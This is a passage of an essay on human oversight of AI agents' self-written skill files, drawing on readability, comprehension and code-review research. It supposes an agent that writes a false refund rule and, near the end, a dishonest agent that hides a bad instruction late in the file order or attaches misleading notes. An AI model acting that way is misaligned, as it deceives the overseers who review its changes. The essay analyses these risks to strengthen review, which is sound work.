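Developers have a reason to limit the size of a skill library even if they don't care about human readers, since too many skills can hurt the agent's performance. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and Wei in which expanding a library to 202 helpful skills lowered the share of tasks passed by 21 percentage points on average. Most failures came from the model choosing the wrong skill or none at all.

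Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, combine several limits in one system. For each task, the system considers only skills from the same category or marked as general. It gives each a score and loads the few with the highest:

score = (1 − *w*) × relevance + *w* × past usefulness

Relevance measures how well the skill matches the task. Past usefulness is a running average of results on tasks where the agent loaded the skill, and the weight *w* sets how much it counts. The system also caps the number of active skills and retires those whose usefulness falls too low. It accepts a revised library only if the agent does better with it on a separate set of tasks.

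The cap and the retirements reduce what an auditor has to read, but they keep whatever gets good results, and the measure of results may be wrong. Suppose the shop used this system and measured success by customer ratings. Long-standing customers would give five stars for their late refunds, which would raise the refund skill's measured usefulness. Rule 4 would therefore help the skill survive pruning and make the agent more likely to load it.

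Retrieval, which means choosing a few skills for each task, shortens only what the agent reads. If the agent loads three median skills from the made-up library of 200, it reads about 2,000 words. Someone who wants to know what the agent might do next month still has to read all 137,000 words, because any of the 200 skills could come up. The selection can also change without anyone editing a skill, since each batch of results changes the usefulness scores.

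Retrieval does help after something has gone wrong. If the shop's log records which three skills the agent loaded for a disputed refund, the manager can start with those. It takes longer to find out whether the library held a better skill that was not loaded. Fixed categories can also spare an auditor some comparisons. If the system never loads refund skills and warehouse skills together, nobody has to check whether their rules conflict, although skills marked as general must still be compared with all the others.

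## What readability scores show about understanding

A manager who has time to read a skill may still not understand it. Premise 3 is that a competent person can. The easiest evidence to obtain on this point is a readability score, which a program computes from surface features such as sentence length. Researchers have begun to publish these scores for agents' instruction files. It is easier to judge what the scores prove if we distinguish readability from comprehensibility and comprehension.

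Readability is how easily a reader gets through the words and sentences. Comprehensibility is how easily a certain kind of reader can work out what the text means, which also depends on what it refers to and what that reader already knows. Comprehension is what a particular reader has understood after reading. *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) similarly distinguishes code's readability, which mainly concerns surface form, from its comprehensibility, which also involves meaning and the reader's thinking.

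Almost anyone would find the shop's first refund rule readable, but a new employee might not know whether "delivery" means the day the courier dropped off the parcel or the day the customer collected it. The rule is therefore less comprehensible to them than to the manager. To learn whether the manager has comprehended the rule, someone has to ask the manager what the agent will do in a particular case.

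### Scoring a refund rule

The best-known readability score for English is Flesch Reading Ease, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. On the usual scale, 90 to 100 is very easy, like a children's book; 60 to 70 is plain English; 30 to 50 is difficult; and below 30 is very difficult.

Here are two ways to write the shop's 30-day rule:

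> A. Give the money back if the item comes back in a month.
>
> B. Refund any unused item that the customer posts within thirty days of the recorded delivery date.

Version A has 12 words and 14 syllables, and version B has 16 words and 29 syllables:

A: 206.835 − 1.015 × 12 − 84.6 × (14 ÷ 12) ≈ 96.0

B: 206.835 − 1.015 × 16 − 84.6 × (29 ÷ 16) ≈ 37.3

Version A is as easy to read as a children's book, but it leaves important details unclear. The month could start with the order or the delivery. The customer might have to get the parcel to the shop by the end of the month, or only post it by then. Version A also doesn't exclude worn shoes. Version B specifies all of this with words like "unused" and "recorded delivery date", whose extra syllables account for most of the 59-point gap. A manager would predict the agent's decisions better with version B.

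The false rule 4, which grants late refunds to customers of more than two years, scores 73 if "30" counts as "thirty", which puts it in the "fairly easy" band with magazines. Changing "more than two years" to "less than two years" would reverse who gets the refund but leave the score the same. Shuffling the words within the sentence wouldn't change the score either, because the formula only counts words, sentences and syllables.

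### The scores of real instruction files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li et al., 2025) applied the formula to 2,303 context files, mostly written by people, from 1,925 public projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or OpenAI Codex. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay et al., 2026) applied it to 1,248 GitHub agentic workflows, which are text files in which developers describe a recurring job, such as sorting bug reports, for an agent to carry out on a schedule or when a certain event occurs.

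| Kind of file | Files | Median words | Median Flesch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code context files | 922 | 485 | 42.4 |
| GitHub Copilot context files | 687 | 535 | 44.4 |
| OpenAI Codex context files | 694 | 335.5 | 51.4 |
| GitHub agentic workflows | 1,248 | 556.5 | 38.8 |

A file of median length would take a person less than three minutes to read. Most of the median readability scores are in the "difficult" band, but there are several reasons to doubt that this means people struggle to understand the files.

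Readability scores can depend heavily on how they are computed. An earlier version of *Agent READMEs* gave median scores of 16.6, 26.6 and 39.6 for the three kinds of context file, with the same numbers of files and the same median lengths as the later version. Between the two versions, the typical Claude Code file moved from "very difficult" to "difficult", with no sign that the files had changed. The researchers most likely computed the score differently.

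Code and tables make this worse, because the formula treats everything as words and sentences. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that it counted tool names and commands in the text as one-syllable words, which raised the score. Tables can lower the score because they contain few full stops, and a program that relies on full stops may treat a table of 100 words as a single sentence. That sentence would lower the score by 101.5 points, whereas five sentences of 20 words would lower it by 20.3.

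Khelifi and colleagues scored the whole body of each workflow, including headings, tables, code and placeholders that software fills in later. About 62% of the files contained blocks of code. The scores ranged from 84.8 down to −555.6. The formula gives −555.6 for a single nine-syllable word, and the shortest file in the collection had one word. The lowest score therefore probably belongs to a file containing little more than a placeholder or a file path, rather than to the most difficult text.

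The paper also lists scores from earlier studies of other texts. Software requirements averaged between 29.5 and 41.1, and abstracts of software engineering papers between about 14 and 21. Those studies didn't score code and tables in the same way, so the comparison is rough, but the workflows score about as well as documents that software developers read at work.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also compared the scores with the judgement of one inspector, who labelled 100 context files as easy, normal or hard to read without seeing their scores. The correlation between labels and scores was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The team then read ten files from each of three score ranges. High-scoring files were mostly flat lists of short commands. Low-scoring files had dense prose about how the parts of a system fit together, and often gave the most complete account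 of it. Rewriting a file to raise its score might therefore remove the information a reviewer most needs.

One inspector's impression of 100 files is weak evidence. The inspector also judged only the files' readability and didn't have to predict what an agent would do.

### Testing 121 metrics on programmers

Researchers who study program comprehension have tested readers for years, though on code. For *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues recruited 50 students and 13 professional developers. Each participant received up to eight Java methods, which are named blocks of code, from a set of 50, and could open related code and search the web.

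After studying a method, participants clicked a button to report whether they had understood it. If they clicked yes, the method disappeared and they answered three questions about it, such as what an abbreviation meant or what the purpose was of other code the method used. The researchers collected 444 evaluations and compared them with 121 metrics, including the number of lines, the depth of nesting, the quality of names, the Flesch score of the programmer's comments and the participant's years of experience.

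None of the metrics had more than a weak correlation with understanding. Of the 73 metrics left after the researchers removed near-duplicates, 51 had essentially no correlation with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlations were about 0.16 in size, and one of them was in the opposite direction from what one would expect, with participants answering slightly fewer questions correctly about code whose vocabulary was more coherent. Models that combined several metrics did better, but the best one still misclassified a third of the evaluations when predicting whether a participant would get at least two answers right.

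To show that readable code can be hard to understand, the paper gives a four-line snippet that fetches a web cookie. The lines are short and the names are sensible, but a programmer who hasn't used the function getCookie can't tell from the snippet whether it might fail or return nothing. A refund rule that mentions "the usual exceptions" would have the same problem, because the words are easy to read but the exceptions are defined elsewhere.

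In about a fifth of the evaluations, the participant claimed to understand the method and then got fewer than two of the three answers right. If the rate is similar for agent instructions, a reviewer's "I understood it" is weak evidence of comprehension. Understanding also varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person, and a score computed from the text alone can't capture differences between readers.

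Later work is a little more favourable to metrics. De Silva and colleagues retrained prediction models on the same data, plus a larger set of readability ratings. Models that judged one snippet at a time improved on simple guessing by an average of at most 33.4%, and often did worse than guessing. Models that predicted which of two snippets people would find easier improved on guessing by up to 137.8%. This suggests that a score may be more useful for comparing two drafts of a skill than for certifying one. But about 12,100 of the 12,500 human measurements were students' ratings of how readable short snippets looked, so the models may have learned mostly to predict apparent readability.

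### Cognitive Complexity

The metrics in that experiment were mostly designed for other purposes, but SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, created Cognitive Complexity to measure how understandable code is. The score rises whenever code departs from running straight through from top to bottom, for example with a condition or a loop, and rises further when one of these is inside another. A condition that contains a loop that contains another loop scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while the same three items one after another score 3.

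*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) pooled data from ten earlier studies, with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 code snippets. If the Cognitive Complexity score reflects how hard code is to understand, people should take longer over higher-scoring code, rate it as less understandable and answer fewer questions about it correctly.

| Measure of understanding | Studies | Expected sign | Average correlation | Range across studies |
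|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | Positive | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| People's ratings of how understandable the code was | 4 | Negative | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | Negative | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

Cognitive Complexity correlated well with how long participants spent on the code and moderately with their ratings of it. It predicted poorly whether they answered correctly, and in some studies people did better on the code with higher scores. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that participants made up for harder code by spending longer on it. If so, high scores are less of a concern for a reviewer with time to spare than for a manager who must approve many edits quickly.

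Later research has challenged the claim that the score improves on older ones. Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the "Cognitive Complexity" Measure*, reanalysed the same data and found that traditional measures, such as the number of lines, correlated with understanding about as well, and that adding Cognitive Complexity barely improved predictions. A new experiment with maintenance tasks didn't support the claim either. The models that Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) built from that experiment had an average error of about 30%, and they concluded that the structure of code is not enough to predict how well people understand it.

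One explanation is that readers differ too much. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* revisited an earlier experiment that found little or no correlation between code measures and understanding, and noted that its participants also varied greatly in skill and experience. *NRevisit* (2025) argues that even a perfect score computed from code could fail for novices and top experts, because neither group is typical. It proposes tracking how often a programmer's eyes return to the same passage, which measures the reader as well as the text.

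Understanding may also depend on how people work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who automatically accepted a coding agent's changes understood the program less well than those who reviewed each file. The study compared people with different habits, so those who reviewed every file may have been more careful in other ways.

All of this evidence comes from code, and readability scores might work better on ordinary prose. But the two main obstacles also apply to prose. A refund skill can refer to a policy it doesn't contain, and a long-serving manager will understand the skill better than a new recruit will.

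### How a displayed score changes people's judgement

A score can also influence the people who see it. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave 43 students the same three Java methods. For each method, the students had to work out what it would return for five inputs and what its documentation said it should return. They then rated how hard the method was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

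The screen displayed an "understandability" value next to the code, on the same scale as the ratings. The researchers had made this value up, and one group always saw a 4 while the other always saw an 8. Ratings added over the three methods averaged 15.40 out of 30 in the first group and 20.83 in the second, a large difference for a made-up number to produce. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first value they are given.

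The displayed value made no difference to performance, with both groups averaging 0.37 on a measure that combined speed and correct answers. The groups differed in how hard they thought the code was, but the experiment found no sign that they differed in how well they understood it.

The students saw the number throughout the task, and every group had one. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) addressed both points with 256 participants, 50 of whom they counted as professionals. Before showing the code, they told some participants that an expert system had rated its difficulty as 3 out of 10 and told others that the rating was 8. A third group got no rating. Participants who were told 8 rated the code as harder than either other group did, and the hint affected professionals as well as students. The experiment measured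 only participants' ratings, so it doesn't show whether the hint changed their comprehension.

Suppose the shop's software put a green "easy to read" badge on each skill. A manager might then feel more confident that they understood rule 4 without understanding it any better. The badge could also make the score look more accurate than it is. If the developers asked managers who had seen the badge whether the skill was easy to understand, many would say yes partly because of the badge, so a fair test would have to hide it.

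### Examples and other supports in 878 skills

A program can check whether a skill contains the kinds of information a reader needs, instead of scoring its sentences. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) looked for four of these kinds in 878 cybersecurity skills from five public collections.

| Support | What it lets a reader find out | Share of skills |
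|---|---|---|
| Operational basis | Which inputs, tools or evidence the skill relies on | 92.1% |
| Output | What kind of result it should produce | 63.0% |
| Limits | Where it does and doesn't apply | 51.4% |
| Example | What a concrete case, sample or expected result looks like | 19.0% |
| All four | | 2.3% |

Only 20 skills had all four supports. If the supports occurred independently of each other, the expected share would be

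0.921 × 0.630 × 0.514 × 0.190 ≈ 0.057

or 5.7%, more than twice the actual figure. Skills that gave an example were therefore less likely than chance would suggest to have the other three supports as well. This may be because each collection has its own house style.

Wen used a program to search the text for headings and phrases such as "Scope", "Sample Output" or "not intended for", and did not test any readers. A heading would count even if the paragraph below it were wrong, and the search could miss a limit that was phrased unusually. Wen didn't compare the results with human labels, so the percentages are approximate. Cybersecurity skills may also differ from those in other fields.

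To illustrate why examples matter, Wen took six skills that look for signs of hidden communication in network logs and tried to set up a first check of each using only its SKILL.md. One skill included a sample of its output, which was enough to set up the check. The other five also worked, but their instructions left out details found only in the accompanying code, such as the exact command to run or the fields in the report. This is a serious obstacle for a reviewer who can't read code, but a test of six skills by one researcher can't establish how often it occurs.

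If rule 4 of the refund skill came with the example "A customer of three years who asks on day 45 gets a refund," the manager would see at once what the agent was going to do, and might object. But Wen warns that examples can mislead by leaving out awkward cases. If the agent had used the kettle as its example without mentioning the recall, rule 4 would have looked better founded than it would with no example.

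### What a test of readers would involve

A good Flesch score shows that a skill has short sentences and short words, not that the manager understands it. A bad score is a reason to look at the text, since the cause may be a tangled sentence or just a table. Scores can also help someone choose between two drafts, as long as a person has checked that both mean the same thing.

The shop could find out by testing staff who might review skills. It would randomly assign each person to read either the current refund skill or a rewritten version. They would have about as much time as a normal review allows, keep the text in front of them, and see no readability score. They would then read descriptions of ten customers, predict what the agent will do for each, and rate how sure they are. One of the ten would be the customer of three years who asks for a refund on day 45. The shop would record the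 share of correct answers, the time taken, and the number of confident wrong answers.

Neither Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, Khelifi and colleagues, nor Wen ran a test like this on instruction files. Premise 3 is plausible for a short skill about everyday matters, such as the four refund rules. Whether it holds for long technical skills is still an open question, and a Flesch score, high or low, neither confirms nor refutes it.

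Even perfect results would leave premise 4 untested, because someone can predict the day-45 refund correctly without knowing that rule 4 is false.

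## How the amount of text affects the faults reviewers find

Premise 4 is that a competent person finds the faults that matter in the time available. The most useful evidence on this comes from software engineering, where programmers have formally inspected each other's work since the 1970s. Researchers have counted the faults that inspectors catch and, in the better studies, the faults they miss. Most of these studies are about code, but a few are about written requirements, which are closer to a refund skill.

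### Recall, density and rate

Suppose the manager reviews a batch of skills and finds six faults. That could be all of them or one in ten. Researchers describe the outcome of a review with three main measures:

recall = faults found ÷ faults present

defect density = faults found ÷ thousands of lines reviewed

reviewing rate = lines reviewed ÷ hours spent

Premise 4 is about recall, the share of a text's faults that reviewers find. Calculating it requires knowing how many faults the text contained, which companies don't know when they review their everyday work. Experimenters get around this by planting faults or by studying the text thoroughly beforehand. Studies of everyday work usually report defect density and reviewing rate instead, because these need only figures that review software can record. Defect density in these studies counts only the faults that reviewers found, so a low figure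 can mean that the text had few faults or that the reviewers missed many.

### The Cisco study

The common rule of reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time comes from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's conferencing software, MeetingPlace, before it entered the shared code. They used Code Collaborator, which displayed the old and new versions side by side and recorded each review's size, how long it took and the faults reviewers logged. SmartBear, which made the program, collected data from 2,500 reviews and summarised the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*.

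Reviewers found far fewer faults per line once a review covered more than 200 lines, and SmartBear set 400 as the absolute maximum. They also found few per line when they read quickly. SmartBear advised reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and thought that anyone reading more than 1,000 probably wasn't looking at the code at all. It also advised stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewers could expect to find about 15 faults an hour.

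Nobody knew how many faults the code contained, so the study couldn't measure what share of them reviewers found. Even the number of faults found is uncertain. According to mikeconley.ca's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a critical reading of the full results, SmartBear didn't consider the program's fault records wholly reliable, so it read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted a fault wherever the review had led to a change in the code. Reviewers found no faults in 61% of the 300, either because the code was clean or because they may have missed some. The Cisco data therefore can't support any figure for the share of faults found, such as the 70 to 90% that one version of the advice gives for people who follow it.

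The study also didn't assign changes of different sizes to reviewers at random. A large change may be mostly code moved from one file to another, which adds few new faults per line. Reviewers would then find fewer faults per line in large changes even if they caught every fault.

SmartBear had a commercial interest too. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that this was a study of lightweight review "using our tool". The company reported that reviewers with the tool found faults seven times as fast as people doing traditional inspections. But it took the figure for traditional inspections from other studies, since nobody at Cisco inspected the same code that way. The results on size may still be right, but they need confirmation from people without a commercial interest.

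### Fifteen faults an hour

Reviewers could find fewer faults per line in reviews of more code even if they never got tired or careless. In the Cisco data, reviewers found fewer than 20 faults an hour in 94% of reviews, regardless of size, and SmartBear concluded that people find faults at a roughly steady rate. If that is right and reviewers stop after a fixed time, the number they find per line has to fall once the code contains more faults than they have time to find.

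Take a reviewer who finds 15 faults an hour and stops after 90 minutes:

15 × 1.5 = 22.5

This reviewer finds at most about 22 faults, however many there are. Suppose the code has 50 faults per thousand lines, the minimum SmartBear expects in new code. A 200-line change then contains 10 faults, and a 2,000-line change contains 100. The last column of the table adds a 2,000-line change with far fewer faults.

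| | 200 lines, 10 faults | 2,000 lines, 100 faults | 2,000 lines, 22 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 40 minutes | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Faults found | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| Recall | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| Defect density (per 1,000 lines) | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| Reviewing rate (lines per hour) | 300 | 1,333 | 1,333 |

The second review found more than twice as many faults as the first, so a manager who counted faults would prefer it, while one who looked at density would prefer the first. Neither measure distinguishes the second review from the third, although one left 78 faults in place and the other left none.

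Density starts to fall at the length where the code contains exactly as many faults as the reviewer has time to find:

22.5 ÷ 50 × 1,000 = 450 lines

That is close to SmartBear's limit of 400, even though this imaginary reviewer works equally well throughout. In mature code with 20 faults per thousand lines, the density of faults found wouldn't start to fall until 1,125 lines. The best size for a review would therefore depend on how faulty the text is, which the reviewer is trying to find out.

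Even so, the long review misses 78 of the 100 faults. In practice it would probably miss more, because a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour covers only 600 lines in 90 minutes and has to skim or skip the rest. Splitting the change into ten reviews of 200 lines would let the reviewer rest between them, but finding all 100 faults would still take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

Many programmers would accept reviews well over SmartBear's limit. In *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) surveyed 75 people who write or review code. The median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines.

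### Planted faults in small and large changes

A better test of the effect of size needs a known number of faults. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli) describes an experiment in which 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed three changes to a text editor with planted faults. The changes had 31 lines with three faults, 233 lines with ten, and 490 lines with nine.

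Some faults are easier to spot than others, so comparing recall for whole changes could mislead. The researchers therefore tested the effect of size with one kind of fault, which they had put in both the small change and one of the larger ones. In this fault, one piece of code expects two values in a fixed order, such as a column's old position and its new one, and another piece supplies them in the wrong order. Each piece looks fine by itself. The experiment confirmed that reviewers catch a larger share of faults in small changes.

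Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference, although participants also had less practice with the review page when they reviewed that change. The result is worrying because the larger changes weren't very large. One was well under SmartBear's 400-line limit and the other was only slightly over it. Recall can apparently drop even within the 200 to 400 lines that the Cisco advice recommends.

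Swapped values and the conflict between rules 1 and 4 of the refund skill are both delocalized faults, which a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the text. Baum and colleagues tested the working memory of 45 participants by having them do sums while remembering letters. Participants with higher scores tended to find more delocalized faults, but the association was moderate, and there was almost none for other faults. The shop therefore couldn't solve its problem just by choosing reviewers with good working memory.

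The researchers also varied the order in which the parts of a change appeared, to see whether putting related parts together helps. They had fewer participants than planned and couldn't tell whether the order made a difference.

### Less attention for later files

GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked whether a file's place in the list affects its review. They began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) discusses the same data and puts the drop in comments at around 16% for each successive file. If the drop stayed constant, the tenth file would get about a fifth as many comments as the first:

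0.84⁹ ≈ 0.21

Later files might get fewer comments for harmless reasons, for instance if files late in the alphabet tend to be simpler. Fregnan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed two files, each with one planted fault. The file's position made no difference for one fault. But even with only two files to read, the odds of finding the other fault (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. For example, if half of the participants who saw that file last had caught the fault, about 74% of those who saw it first would have done so.

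Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked at what happened to files after their review. They collected 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file, from 182 projects in five programming languages. Each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that any one file received a comment by about 8.7%. Take a file that has an even chance of a comment in a pull request of two files. With nine more files in the list, its odds fall from 1 to

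0.913⁹ ≈ 0.44

which is a chance of about 31%.

The researchers then checked whether each file was later involved in a bug fix. 56.7% of files in first position were, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. This effect is much weaker than the one in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment. That may be partly because the measure is crude, since a busy file will keep needing fixes however well people review it. Programmers also have tests and other checks that can catch what a tired reviewer misses. A skill written in plain language often has no such second check, so inattention could do more damage.

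Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Rahman and colleagues point out that a file may attract comments because it is complicated or badly written, and that a reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting. If the shop's manager left twelve comments on an update to the skills, that would show that the manager had looked at it but not that the update was now sound.

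Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs, and both much smaller and much larger ones did worse, which suggests that less text isn't always safer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context. Another possibility is that many small changes are quick repairs to code that breaks often and will soon break again. The data come from project histories, not an experiment, so they can't separate these explanations. But lack of context is a plausible problem for instructions too, because a diff that shows one new rule in a long skill may leave out the older rule it contradicts.

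A dishonest agent that names its own files could also exploit file order by giving a file with a bad instruction a name that puts it near the end of the list.

### Inspecting written requirements

Before programmers build a system, someone often writes a requirements specification, which describes what the system must do. Like a skill, it sets out how others should behave in various situations, and readers can't run it to check whether it is right.

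In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta gave two specifications to 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, after an earlier experiment with 48 graduate students. One specification, for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant, had 24 pages and 42 known faults. The other, for a car's cruise control, had 31 pages and 26 known faults. The faults arose naturally as people wrote and adapted the documents. Only the overview of each specification was in ordinary prose, and the rest used a formal notation based on tables, so the experiment is partial evidence about plain language.

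The developers worked in teams of three. Each person had up to two hours to look for faults alone, and the team then met for up to two hours to compile a list. Teams used one of three reading methods. Ad hoc readers received a description of the kinds of fault and looked for all of them in their own way. Checklist readers also got a list of general questions, such as whether the document clearly defined every interface. Each member of a scenario team followed a step-by-step procedure for one class of fault: inconsistent data, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

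The table gives the average share of the known faults that a team found.

| Reading method | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control | Students, water level | Students, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 24% | 27% | 43% | 31% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% | 41% | 24% |
| Scenario | 43% | 33% | 57% | 45% |

Professional teams without scenarios missed about four faults in five, and those with scenarios missed more than half. These documents were shorter than many playbooks and skill libraries, and three people read each one. The true share missed may have been higher, because the researchers could count only the faults they had discovered. Each figure for professionals is an average of two teams, so the percentages could easily have been different. It is also unclear why the students did better than the professionals.

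Giving reviewers scenarios, each with a narrow task, raised the share of faults they found from 21% to 38% among professionals and from 35% to 51% among students. They found more in total even though Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios covered only about half the faults that the checklist did. At the shop, one person could trace each refund rule to a written policy and would find none for rule 4. A second could try the rules on made-up customers and look for any who get two different answers, such as the customer of three years who asks on day 45. A third could list the situations a refund policy should cover and notice that the skill doesn't mention recalls.

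Porter and Votta found that reviewers with a checklist did no better than those without one, and professionals did worse with one. This may be because the checklist's questions were general and came with no method for answering them. But Horizons, a research magazine, reports a University of Zurich study in which checklists made code review more efficient.

These results also cast doubt on the rate of 15 faults an hour. In the professional group, teams did best when they used the scenario method on the water-level document, finding about 18 of its 42 faults. If all three members used their full two hours, each found an average of three faults an hour, and including the meeting time would lower that rate. At three faults an hour, the reviewer in the earlier example would find four or five faults in 90 minutes instead of 22.

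### Adding reviewers

If one person misses most of the faults, an obvious response is to ask more people. Suppose each reviewer has the same chance *p* of finding any given fault, and that they work independently. Then *k* reviewers together should have a recall of

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.3, one reviewer finds 30% of the faults, two find 51% and four find 76%.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested whether larger teams do better in practice. For 18 months, they randomly assigned reviewers to each new piece of code, about 300 lines long, for a compiler that developers at Lucent were writing. One or two teams reviewed each piece, and each team had one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, the author sometimes had to fix the faults the first team had found before the second team began.

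Across 88 inspections, team size and splitting reviewers into separate teams didn't significantly affect how many faults people found per thousand lines. Single reviewers did worse than teams of two, and the researchers stopped using them early because relying on one reviewer was putting the product at risk. But teams of four did no better than teams of two, and splitting four people into two pairs didn't help either. With only 13 inspections by teams of four, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of the jump from 51% to 76% that independent reviewers would produce.

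In most teams, no two people found the same fault while preparing, so duplicate findings don't explain the loss. Porter and colleagues suspect that it happened in the meetings, where larger teams dismissed a bigger share of what their members had reported, possibly including some real faults. Studies differ on whether meetings are worthwhile. In this experiment, people first noticed 30% of the faults at the meeting. In Porter and Votta's experiment with professionals, meetings added 5% of the known faults and lost 6.7% that someone had already found.

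*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) reports that other researchers have also found that two reviewers do as well as a larger group. It also says that researchers have long regarded expertise as the best predictor of how well a review works. With the refund skill, for example, four temporary employees might all approve rule 4, while one person who handled the kettle recall might object immediately.

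A second reviewer can also help estimate how much both have missed. If one finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *m* faults are on both lists, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If two managers each find five faults and four of them are the same, there are probably about six in all. If they share only one, there may be 25. Porter and colleagues considered this method but rejected it for their data, because reviewers often found no faults in common and the formula then has no answer. The method also assumes that every fault is about equally easy to find. If nothing in the text reveals a fault like rule 4, neither manager would list it, and the estimate would be too low.

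The experiment also shows how much the rate of finding faults depends on what counts as a fault. Of the issues that teams recorded at meetings, 22% needed no change, 60% concerned style or readability, and only 18% were faults, meaning that they broke a requirement, violated the design or made the program inefficient. Per thousand lines, inspections typically took 22 person-hours and found 12 such faults, or roughly one every two person-hours. SmartBear counted any code change that resulted from the review, so its definition would also have included many improvements in style.

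### From code to instructions

The numbers in this research shouldn't carry over to agent instructions. A line in a skill may be a whole paragraph, while a line of code may contain a single command. Most public SKILL.md files would also fall within a 400-line limit. In the 15-faults-an-hour example, the number of faults in a given amount of text determined how long a review could be before recall fell, and nobody knows how many faults a thousand words of instructions typically contain.

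The limits on readers' time, attention and memory should carry over better, because they have little to do with programming. A manager has a fixed amount of time, tends to give later files less attention, and has to remember one rule while reading another. Prose is easier to read than code, so a manager may cover more of it in an hour, but that helps only with faults visible in a single sentence. To find a conflict between two rules, the manager still has to compare them, and a fast reader might read both without doing so.

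For rule 4, the most important difference between code and instructions is where the evidence of a fault is. Baum and colleagues made sure that reviewers could notice every fault from the code alone. The proof that rule 4 is false is in a case record and in a policy that the skill doesn't contain. A reader can see that rule 4 conflicts with rule 1, but may take it for a deliberate exception. Reviewers might find almost none of the faults of this kind even in a four-line skill, so keeping the text short isn't enough unless the reviewer also has the record.

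Code usually also goes through some automatic checking before it reaches reviewers. In the Lucent experiment, authors could request an inspection only once their code had compiled without warnings, which removes many slips before anyone reads it. No compiler checks the instructions that an AI system writes for itself, so reviewers may find plenty of trivial problems in them and have less time to check the facts behind a rule.

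An agent can make review easier by explaining each edit. In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the author had explained the change in notes meant to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found very few faults in those cases. SmartBear saw two possible reasons. Writing the notes might have led authors to find and fix their own mistakes, or reading them might have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author said. After reading 300 of these reviews, SmartBear favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code. A post on mikeconley.ca calls the second more convincing and asks how often reviewers found faults in the annotated lines, which SmartBear didn't report.

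The second explanation is more worrying when the author is an agent. If the agent attached a note to rule 4 saying that staff had made an exception for a loyal customer who then left a five-star review, the manager could check every detail against the case record and still not learn about the recall.

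## How changes to agent instruction files are reviewed today

In everyday work, a change to an agent's instructions may take effect without anyone examining it, whereas researchers in the inspection experiments asked people to look for faults and gave them time to do so. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, measured how often such changes go unexamined in public software projects, where pull requests record who commented on what. They also tested whether AI could review the changes instead of people.

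### Why instruction files lack an oracle

Code has several oracles, or independent means of telling whether it is correct. A compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of its language, and a test suite runs the program on known cases and compares the results with the right answers. There is no comparable oracle for whether a rule in plain English is true, necessary, up to date and safe.

Developers can test an agent on a fixed set of tasks. This shows how the instructions affect what the agent does, but an edit can have its intended effect and still be wrong. If the shop tested its agent after the agent added rule 4, the agent would follow the rule and give late refunds to long-standing customers. The test would count this as a failure only if its author already knew that the shop has no such policy.

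Software can check some statements in these files. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 statements about file and folder locations against the code of 3,346 projects. About 5% pointed to something the researchers couldn't find, but they estimate that only 2.2% were real errors. The figure for READMEs, the introductions that projects write for people, was 3.5%. When a change to the code made such a statement wrong, developers corrected it 61% of the time.

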